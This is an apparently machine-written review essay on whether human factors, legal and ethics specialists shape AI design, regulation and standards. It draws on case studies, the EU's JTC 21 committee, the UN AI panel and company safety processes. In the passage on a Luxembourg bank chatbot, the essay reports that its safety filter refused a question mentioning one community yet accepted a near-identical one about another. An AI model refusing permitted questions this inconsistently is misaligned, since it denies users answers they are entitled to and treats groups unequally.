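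| Z-Inspection | Experts from several fields, working with developers | An assessment and recommendations | One paper credits it with better ethical alignment and more trust |

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how five people, including a former appeals court judge, analysed a clinical system between March 2024 and January 2025. The system predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, so that staff can decide whom to move when beds run out. The group began with a one-day sprint, held a second workshop six months later, and finished with six weekly meetings to work on a shared document.

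Their map showed that the AI Act gives duties to the company and the hospital but largely leaves it to them to look after clinicians and patients, whereas researchers on explainable AI pay close attention to clinicians and patients. Neither half of the team would easily have seen this gap alone. The team presents it as an opportunity for explainable AI, the field of some of its members, so another group might have proposed a different way to fill it.

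The toolkit took longer and involved more argument. Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* that the two teams met online every week and twice in person for two days. They had planned to leave out any way of marking a task as complete, because responsible development never really ends. The company's staff pointed out that projects have deadlines and finite budgets, and the teams eventually used colours to show progress without marking tasks as complete. Advisers made 177 comments on the second draft, and 74 people tried the toolkit in three user sessions. Several asked whether finishing every task would make them fully compliant. It would not, so the teams added a notice about what users could expect.

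By contrast, the 13 people at the British workshop rarely disagreed. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, suggest this was because the questions were general and few participants were building AI tools. People agree more easily when they don't have to build what they recommend. The workshop was better suited to collecting problems than to solving them.

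An embedded ethicist stays with a project and has to deal with the results of their own advice. *Embedded ethics*, a proposal for medical AI, calls for regular exchanges between ethicists and technical staff throughout development. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* adds that the ethicist should attend team meetings and, where possible, work in the same place as the team, to learn how the project runs in practice. According to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, the Center for Neurotechnology kept a dedicated ethics team in its research programme for ten years.

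Z-Inspection is more formal. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes its phases, in which experts set up the assessment, map the ethical, technical and legal issues, and then resolve them or recommend what to do. *Auditing of AI* (2024) summarises its use in healthcare and environmental monitoring, and says it is useful because it gives experts from different backgrounds a structured way to agree. The project in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) used it while designing a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data. The method does not cover legal questions in detail, so the team added a human rights assessment that took account of Korean law.

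The claim of better ethical alignment and more trust comes from *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025), which cites a 2022 paper by Zicari and colleagues. Trust is a weak measure because a thorough and friendly process could raise it without making the system safer.

### Words and levels of detail

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, use the word "robustness" to explain why engineers and lawyers can't easily judge each other's work. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer reading the word in Article 15 of the AI Act will think about obligations and the state of the art. Both might approve a test report without realizing that it addresses only one of their questions.

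Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, found similar trouble when they interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. They gave each expert 40 cards naming ways to explain or challenge an AI decision, and asked them to sort the cards into groups. The experts often grouped the explanations together, but put the ways to challenge a decision under headings as different as control, appeals, judicial remedies and auditing. Some of them had not met the word "contestability", which designers use for being able to challenge a decision, and one preferred "redress".

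Hummel's team dealt with this by comparing the legal and technical roles. The research literature has a single "regulator", while the AI Act has several. The developer of the intensive-care system is partly its own regulator, because it may assess its own compliance. A glossary would probably not have shown this. Hollanek and colleagues more simply used the Act's definition of "transparency" throughout their toolkit. Shared definitions are not always enough, however. At the startup, one participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after Jarvers had simplified them.

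Teams also have to decide how much detail to discuss. One expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed found it very hard to avoid both getting lost in details and overgeneralising. The AI Act has 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals, so Hummel and colleagues concentrated on which duties each party owes, and to whom, and left most technical requirements aside. That kept the work manageable but left open how certain a prediction must be before a clinician should act on it, the kind of question that most needs both professions.

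Working from examples is a better way to find the right level. Buscemi and colleagues tested a chatbot at a Luxembourg bank for bias. With the bank's customer service staff, they expanded their list of sensitive categories from seven to eleven, and the staff then sketched more than a hundred test cases in three languages. The staff, who talk to customers every day, helped choose cases that neither the legal text nor the technical literature would have supplied. The researchers found no open discrimination in thousands of runs, but the chatbot's safety filter sometimes refused a question that mentioned one community and accepted an almost identical question about another. They say they cannot show that their framework improved the outcome, because that would take a controlled comparison.

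### Joining late, with no power to insist

The startup's logging tool shows how late legal advice can create extra work. The tool records which customer organisation used the AI, but not which person. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires a record of who verified a result. To record this, the company would have to change how it handles logins and logs, and might run into privacy law. The omission was reasonable at the time because the company's products aren't high-risk, but the change would have been much easier if a lawyer had raised the point while the developers were designing the login. Similarly, one expert in the card study said that systems often lacked technical explanations only because nobody had thought about them at the start.

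The intensive-care developers consulted clinicians earlier. They held a workshop, interviewed several clinicians and followed one on ward rounds to refine what the explanations had to do. Embedded ethics applies the same remedy to a whole project by involving specialists from early on. The drawback is that specialists who join early spend some time on features that the team later drops.

Early access achieves little if colleagues can ignore the advice. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) says that ethicists inside companies have to persuade people, and gives the elimination of Google's Ethical AI team as an example of how badly this can end. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite earlier research in which ethics staff took personal risks when they pressed for changes.

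At the startup, the governance officer relied on other people's authority. The technology chief approved the workshop and the schedule, and the developers had less reason to resist the actions because they had proposed them themselves. This worked for small tasks but did not give the governance officer any power to stop a release. Law can supply some of the missing authority. One expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed said that legal studies could give design research "a bit more punch", because a company that ignores the law may be unable to sell its product.

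*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) asked company ethics staff whether product teams had to consult them and how much of their own work began only after a product was in use. An auditor could ask any AI developer the same two questions, and would learn more about its ethics staff's authority from the answers than from an organisation chart.

### Customers, owners and deadlines

Commercial pressure affected even projects that everyone supported. The startup's programmers hit a technical problem on the first day of installing the logging tool. The technology chief allowed them only one more day because a longer delay could have made the company miss a customer's deadline. They finished in time, but they wanted this tool, and a requirement that only auditors cared about might have had to wait.

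Jarvers reduced the cost of the workshop by holding it during a two-day strategy meeting for which remote staff were already travelling to headquarters. Choosing tools that both help meet legal requirements and improve the product also helps, though it favours requirements that teams were unlikely to neglect anyway.

Ownership can also change during a project. A global consulting firm bought the Italian company while the toolkit was being developed, and the partners had to ask whether a free toolkit still made sense. The new owner decided to keep the main version free and sell customised private copies. This solution was partly luck, as Hollanek and colleagues more or less admit, because the buyer's plans suited theirs. They advise other teams to discuss possible changes of ownership before the work begins.

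The cost of testing may be the main obstacle for very small companies. Buscemi and colleagues describe Covenance, an Italian startup whose product uses AI agents to help with data protection assessments. The startup joined a pilot of a regulatory sandbox, where companies test systems under official supervision. It had to pay the whole computing bill, which limited the number of tests. The pilot also had no data protection specialists for the assessment stage, so the technical testers wrote the test questions and assumed what the right answers were. Buscemi and colleagues suggest considering shared infrastructure, which might solve the cost problem but would not supply the missing specialists.

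### Models that change during the study

Participants in the British workshop worried that researchers cannot repeat a study once a company has updated the model. Many studies of how people use AI last only hours or weeks, but habits such as relying on a chatbot may take months to form. A longer study would capture the habit, but the company might change or replace the product before the study ends.

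Pi and colleagues propose combining usage logs with interviews or diaries, and pooling the results in "living" reviews that researchers keep up to date. More modestly, the intensive-care team chose explanation methods that work with any neural network, because it expected to retrain and sometimes restructure its model. The explanation software should therefore still work after an update, although clinicians might read the new explanations differently.

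Buscemi and colleagues estimate that a company can revise its tests within days or weeks, while national guidance takes months and European standards or laws take years. Their framework shows how far rules lag behind tests but does not shorten the delay. In practice, the best a mixed team can do is agree in advance which findings it must recheck after each update.

### What is particular to HFE

Most of these obstacles would face any outside expert. Lawyers, ethicists and HFE specialists can all arrive late, use unfamiliar words and lack the power to delay a product, and Hancock's doubts about HFE's influence apply almost as well to ethics. Four other difficulties seem to affect HFE more than law or ethics, but the evidence for them is thinner because these studies mostly involved lawyers, ethicists and engineers.

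Developers may think they have already done the human factors work, though few would think the same about the legal work. The startup's programmers saw good oversight as a result of their own design choices, and they may have been right. HFE specialists therefore have to show that a review screen can look sensible and still fail. The quickest way is probably to let the developers watch a user miss an error.

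It can also be unclear who should pay for HFE. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, interviewed 35 people involved with AI in English healthcare between 2019 and 2021, only one of them as a human factors expert. A regulator described products that do well on plenty of test data, but said the "more human part" of introducing them gets less attention. The developer has finished its work by then, and the hospital may assume that an approved product is safe to use. Some clinicians had begun to fill the gap, and one described the job as "a bridge between the clinical side and the technical side". Such people are valuable, but a hospital that depends on one has a problem when that person leaves.

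HFE specialists need access to people at work, whereas a lawyer can start from documents. On the intensive-care project, the developers arranged this access and followed the clinician themselves. People outside the profession can evidently learn some HFE methods. That helps small companies that can't afford a specialist, but someone who has learned to observe users may not know how to design a trial or judge its results.

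Updates are also harder for HFE specialists to test. A computer can rerun thousands of chatbot tests overnight, but nobody can repeat a study of 15 nurses that quickly. The workshop participants added that policymakers prefer numbers and that many regulators employ few social scientists apart from economists. HFE specialists can partly meet this preference by measuring reaction times and missed errors. What they learn by watching a ward for a week may matter more, but it is harder to quantify.

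### Getting inside the largest developers

This evidence comes mainly from small firms, universities, healthcare and one bank, and very little of it comes from the companies that build the most capable models. The startup builds on other companies' models, and its technology chief could settle the plan in a few meetings. At a company like OpenAI, different groups run the training, recommend safeguards and approve a release. Changing a training run that several of those groups have already approved is a much bigger task than persuading eight developers in an afternoon.

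The gap exists largely because companies keep their processes confidential to protect them from competitors, so outside researchers seldom see how a team works. Jarvers had access as an existing employee of the startup. The startup checked the paper for commercially sensitive information but had no right to block its findings, a fair arrangement that other companies could copy. An insider still has a stake in the result. The study partly addressed this with an outside facilitator and weekly meetings with Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection to the company.

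*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes that independent assessors work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI examined how these companies use AI in their own research and operations. The paper concludes that such assessments are feasible and valuable, but that the pilots were limited in scope and did not cover every safety-critical aspect. The heads of xAI and Microsoft have also signalled general support for the idea.

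Such assessors judge a company's arrangements but take no part in the design, so the pilots are closer to outside review than to a mixed team. With the right access, though, the assessors could learn things that interviews and published policies do not reveal, such as when a specialist first saw a design, whether anyone changed it on that person's advice, and what happened when following the advice might have delayed a release.

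## Who takes part now

Public bodies that work on AI often publish how many of their members are women and which countries members come from, but rarely how many are engineers, lawyers or psychologists. The HFE researchers complained in 2023 that there was little evidence of their discipline influencing AGI development, and without these figures it is hard to check whether that is still true. Membership lists, short biographies and one survey give part of the answer.

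### A survey of Europe's AI standards committee

In January 2023, groups representing small businesses and trade unions started a task group on inclusiveness within JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act. The task group surveyed the committee's members and observers in spring 2025. ETUC, whose representative chairs the task group, reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people (75%) replied, but warns that the replies may not represent the whole committee.

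The survey covered country, gender, the interest each person represents, experience of standards work and time spent on it. According to ETUC, it also covered familiarity with the AI Act and with health, safety and fundamental rights. An earlier ETUC newsletter also mentions "skills". None of these descriptions mentions profession or academic discipline.

The question about interests is about whom people speak for, so the answers don't show their expertise. A trade union could send a lawyer, an ergonomist or an economist, and all three would count as representing workers.

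Sources disagree about which interests the experts on the JTC 21 committee represent. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reached nearly the opposite result. The campaign group, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, searched online for people who said they took part in the committee and found 143.

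| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The campaign group adds the first two rows to get a corporate majority of 55%, because consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. But a consultant filling in a survey might well choose "independent". If all 24 did so, the corporate share would fall to 38% and the Commission's majority would appear, with no change in the committee's membership.

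The 49 people who did not reply could also change the result. If just over half of the 146 respondents, or about 74 people, came from outside industry, the true share could be anywhere between 38% and 63%. The campaign group's sample could be biased in a different way, because people who advertise their committee work online may differ from those who don't.

The Commission cannot settle the matter from its own records, because the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) agrees with the campaign group that members come largely from industry, and attributes the limited role of academics and civil society to a lack of money or awareness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts over 1,000 contributors, including people in the national bodies. The 195 people eligible for the survey would be less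 than a fifth of them.

Some lawyers and ethicists take part. The European Commission (2025) told the campaign group that experts in fundamental rights are much more active in this work than in standards for other product safety laws. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, is among the experts who have criticised the process from experience. She and Patricia Shaw argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that it lacks adequate public scrutiny and opportunities to participate. There is no comparable public evidence that HFE specialists take part, although the committee has been drafting clauses on reaction times and automation bias.

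### How a few people can shape a standard

A head count is a poor guide to influence on this committee, because a multinational with branches in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries support very similar views, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Nobody else has confirmed this account, but a second participant described experts from one company defending each other's comments across national delegations.

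Preparation also helps. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that drafts often start with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. An HFE specialist who brought a tested method for measuring automation bias would have the same advantage, even if everyone else in the working group was an engineer.

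Small organisations can hold important posts too. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays part of their costs. Its annual grants for work on all standards, including those for AI, average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. An environmental coalition has the same formal status but seems mostly to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

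Drafts have become harder to influence late in the process. In October 2025, when the standards were badly delayed, the European standards bodies asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups to finish six of them. ETUC reports that these groups were to consist of experts who were already active. This was a sensible way to save time, but it favoured existing participants. The wider working groups would receive the drafts for final comments, when a newcomer might correct a clause but would have little chance of redesigning a test.

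The Commission checks a standard before it gains legal force. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from its digital department and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. The Commission says their expertise covers AI and standardisation. The Joint Research Centre also ran the experiment on human oversight in recruitment and lending, so the Commission employs people who understand how overseers behave, though they may not have reviewed these drafts.

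One of the Commission's criteria could limit what HFE specialists gain from the standards. Under the checklist for reviewers, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Read strictly, this would stop a harmonised standard from requiring a company to employ an HFE specialist. The criterion evidently allows some exceptions, since the draft on quality management included clauses on staff competence. A requirement for evidence from realistic trials would fit the checklist better and would probably lead companies to hire someone who could run the trials.

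### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people applied. The selection took account of expertise, interdisciplinary perspective, geography and gender, and no country could have more than two members. The UN reports that the panel has 19 women and 21 men, but for disciplines it names only three broad backgrounds: core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact.

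The United Nations' *Panel Members* includes short biographies, which allow a more detailed count. The table sorts members by the main field in their biography, though some placements are a matter of judgement because several people fit more than one row.

| Main field in the biography | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science, AI, data science or engineering | 28 |
| Computing with a clear link to how people interact with computers | 4 |
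| Physics | 2 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Children's rights | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |

None of the panel's biographies identifies its subject as a human factors specialist or a lawyer. But Xu counts human-computer interaction and user experience as human factors fields, alongside human factors engineering. By that definition the panel has several human factors specialists, including Juho Kim, who researches human-AI interaction, and Alvitta Ottley, who specialises in human-computer interaction and data visualisation.

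A narrower definition of human factors expertise would require experience of people at work in places such as control rooms and cockpits, which none of the biographies includes. The difference matters because a specialist in human-computer interaction could judge whether an operator will understand an alert, but staffing and authority are questions for organisational ergonomics.

The biographies are also only two or three sentences long, and at least two don't mention what the person studied. Andrei Neznamov's describes his work on AI governance at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Jian Wang's names the university he graduated from. The panel could therefore include a lawyer or psychologist whom the list does not identify as one.

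The members elected the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs, so the panel's leadership is more mixed than its membership. Mennatallah El-Assady, a member who works on interactive visualisation, told UN News that the panel was "not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field" and also wanted to ensure that humans are central to decisions (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026, *Putting humans at the centre*). The panel may form working groups and consult outside experts, which would be the easiest way to add people who study operators.

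### The same names on several lists

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) is the other main international summary of the evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its Expert Advisory Panel, which gave technical feedback only. An earlier version of the panel, listed in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, included a professor of digital law nominated by Italy, along with senior officials, science advisers and a company's chief technology officer. The project has therefore had some legal input, though only as advice to the writers.

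The writers are harder to classify by discipline. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), lists two lead writers and a writing group of 11. It gives an institution for most of them, including Oxford, Harvard, Stanford and several policy organisations. These affiliations don't show each person's discipline, so the group may or may not include a specialist in human factors and ergonomics (HFE).

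A third document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), also lists contributors by institution. The 14 members of its steering committee include the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Max Tegmark, whose fictional AGI Prometheus gave HFE researchers their first test case. Six people from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator, helped to steer, write or organise the document. It is unusual for regulators to be so closely involved in a research agenda from the start.

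The three groups overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the safety report and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann were lead writers in Singapore and also belonged to the safety report's writing group. If HFE is missing from all three, its absence is closer to one piece of evidence than three, because the same people may have drawn on the same contacts. The overlap could also help HFE researchers, because persuading just a few people could get a subject into several influential documents.

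HFE research on AGI also comes from a small group of researchers, and two such groups can each publish a lot without reading each other's work. A joint paper would be stronger evidence that the groups are in contact than a membership list, especially if it reported a method that neither group already used.

### Consulted, employed or able to refuse

Employees of AI companies are easy to find on public bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, four from IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. The UN panel includes researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, who serve in a personal capacity. People from outside disciplines who join or advise the companies are much harder to trace, because a company chooses what to publish about its staff and advisers.

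Companies consult outsiders, as Anthropic did with Irregular and METR. Both specialise in testing AI, so they are independent but do not necessarily add expertise from another discipline. The assessors in the recent pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI had better access, but the paper on the pilots does not mention a veto.

Employed specialists have more chances to influence a design before it is finished. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group draws on several functions, which are parts of the company such as the legal or security department. Each function may contain people from one profession or many, so an HFE specialist could belong to the group without having a job title that shows it. The group only makes recommendations, so that specialist's advice could still be rejected.

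The right to refuse belongs to very few people. The table compares this power across the bodies for which it is reasonably clear.

| Who | What they can do | Who can overrule or ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Assess the evidence and report every year | Any government |
| Advisers to the International AI Safety Report | Give technical feedback | The chair and writers |
| Experts on JTC 21 | Draft a standard | The national members who vote on it |
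| European Commission | Refuse to cite a standard in the Official Journal | The EU's courts |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards | The company's leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approve or reject safeguards and releases | The board, through its safety committee |

National members voted down the first draft on quality management. The Commission can refuse a standard, and the AI Act also lets it issue binding "common specifications" if the standards fall short. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to issue any at that stage.

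The table omits the staff on call at OpenAI. The 30-minute rule for pausing an activity gives them more direct power over a running system than an adviser has, though no say over a release. HFE specialists also know how to study these employees' workload, screens and working hours. A company that wanted to use HFE well could start with these staff, without creating a new committee.

The 30-minute limit is a human factors decision no matter who made it, but outsiders cannot tell whether an HFE specialist contributed. A company could explain in one sentence what profession whoever chose the limit belongs to and what evidence supports it.

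### A standard for ethicists

JTC 21 has drafted a standard, prEN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, so ethicists may soon have a formal description of their job in AI. ETUC describes it as a framework of the knowledge, skills and attitudes needed for the work, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. National bodies took comments from September to December 2025 and approved the draft with comments. The working group was still discussing those comments in February 2026.

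The standard, prEN 18274, could help a manager who wants to hire an ethicist but cannot judge the applicants. It could also help an ethicist refuse work that belongs to a lawyer or an engineer. However, it deals only with ethicists' competence and not with their authority, so there is some danger that a company could hire a qualified ethicist, name them in its documents and ignore their advice.

This standard will have little legal effect because the Commission did not request it, so companies will gain no presumption of conformity by following it. According to ETUC, the committee gives priority to the standards that the Commission did request. A related project to teach organisations about AI ethics and social concerns was awaiting re-evaluation in September 2025.

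ETUC's newsletters mention no equivalent standard for HFE specialists. They report four international projects on HFE subjects, run by the AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. One gives guidance on human oversight. The other three cover "human-machine teaming", in which people and AI systems share a task: a general framework, a collection of examples, and requirements for organisations that want to work this way. Engineers could write all four without HFE specialists, but they would probably have to rediscover some of what those specialists already know.

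### People who can work in two fields

Most of the reported training related to the European standards prepares people to take part in committees. France's standards body, AFNOR, has been developing courses for current and future members of JTC 21. ANEC's AI task force, which began in early 2025, has nine consumer specialists from eight countries and prepares them to join their national committees. Such training is probably the fastest way to bring more disciplines into standards work, because participants already have expertise and only need to learn the procedure.

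They would not produce the people trained in both AI and HFE that Cummings wanted, because that training takes years of study or a job that demands both. A few university posts already combine different fields. On the UN panel, Aleksandra Korolova is a professor of both computer science and public affairs at Princeton. Hoda Heidari's post at Carnegie Mellon covers machine learning and societal computing, and she is also affiliated with the university's work on human-computer interaction. Neither biography mentions training in HFE.

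Books are easier to supply than people with practical experience. Xu wrote the opening chapter of a handbook on human-centred AI that is meant to connect ideas with methods and practice. An engineer could learn from the handbook what reduced situation awareness is, but recognising it in a tired colleague takes practice that a book cannot provide.

Xu also points to an encouraging precedent. In the 1980s, developers built personal computers mainly for experts and often neglected ordinary users' needs. The response to that neglect helped to create the fields of human-computer interaction and user experience. But companies had a commercial reason to care, since customers could choose a product that was easier to use. The public cannot choose between control rooms in the same way, so AI developers will face less market pressure to look after the people who supervise their models.

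### The complaint of 2023

HFE's ideas are easier to find in AI law, standards and company practice than they were in 2023. The AI Act mentions automation bias, a draft European standard includes clauses on testing for it, and OpenAI has set a time limit for staff who respond to alerts. Researchers in human-computer interaction also sit on the UN panel.

HFE specialists are still hard to find in these bodies. The UN's biographies do not identify one, the lists of writers do not give disciplines, and OpenAI describes its main safety group by function. This is weak evidence that none take part, because a job title may not show a person's discipline. It is better evidence that these bodies do not think the discipline worth recording, since they carefully record other details about their members.

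JTC 21 could improve the evidence with little effort by also asking respondents to its next survey what they trained in and which clauses they helped to write. The answers could stay anonymous, so the committee would not break its confidentiality rules. An auditor could ask an AI developer similar questions, as well as who had the power to delay its last release.
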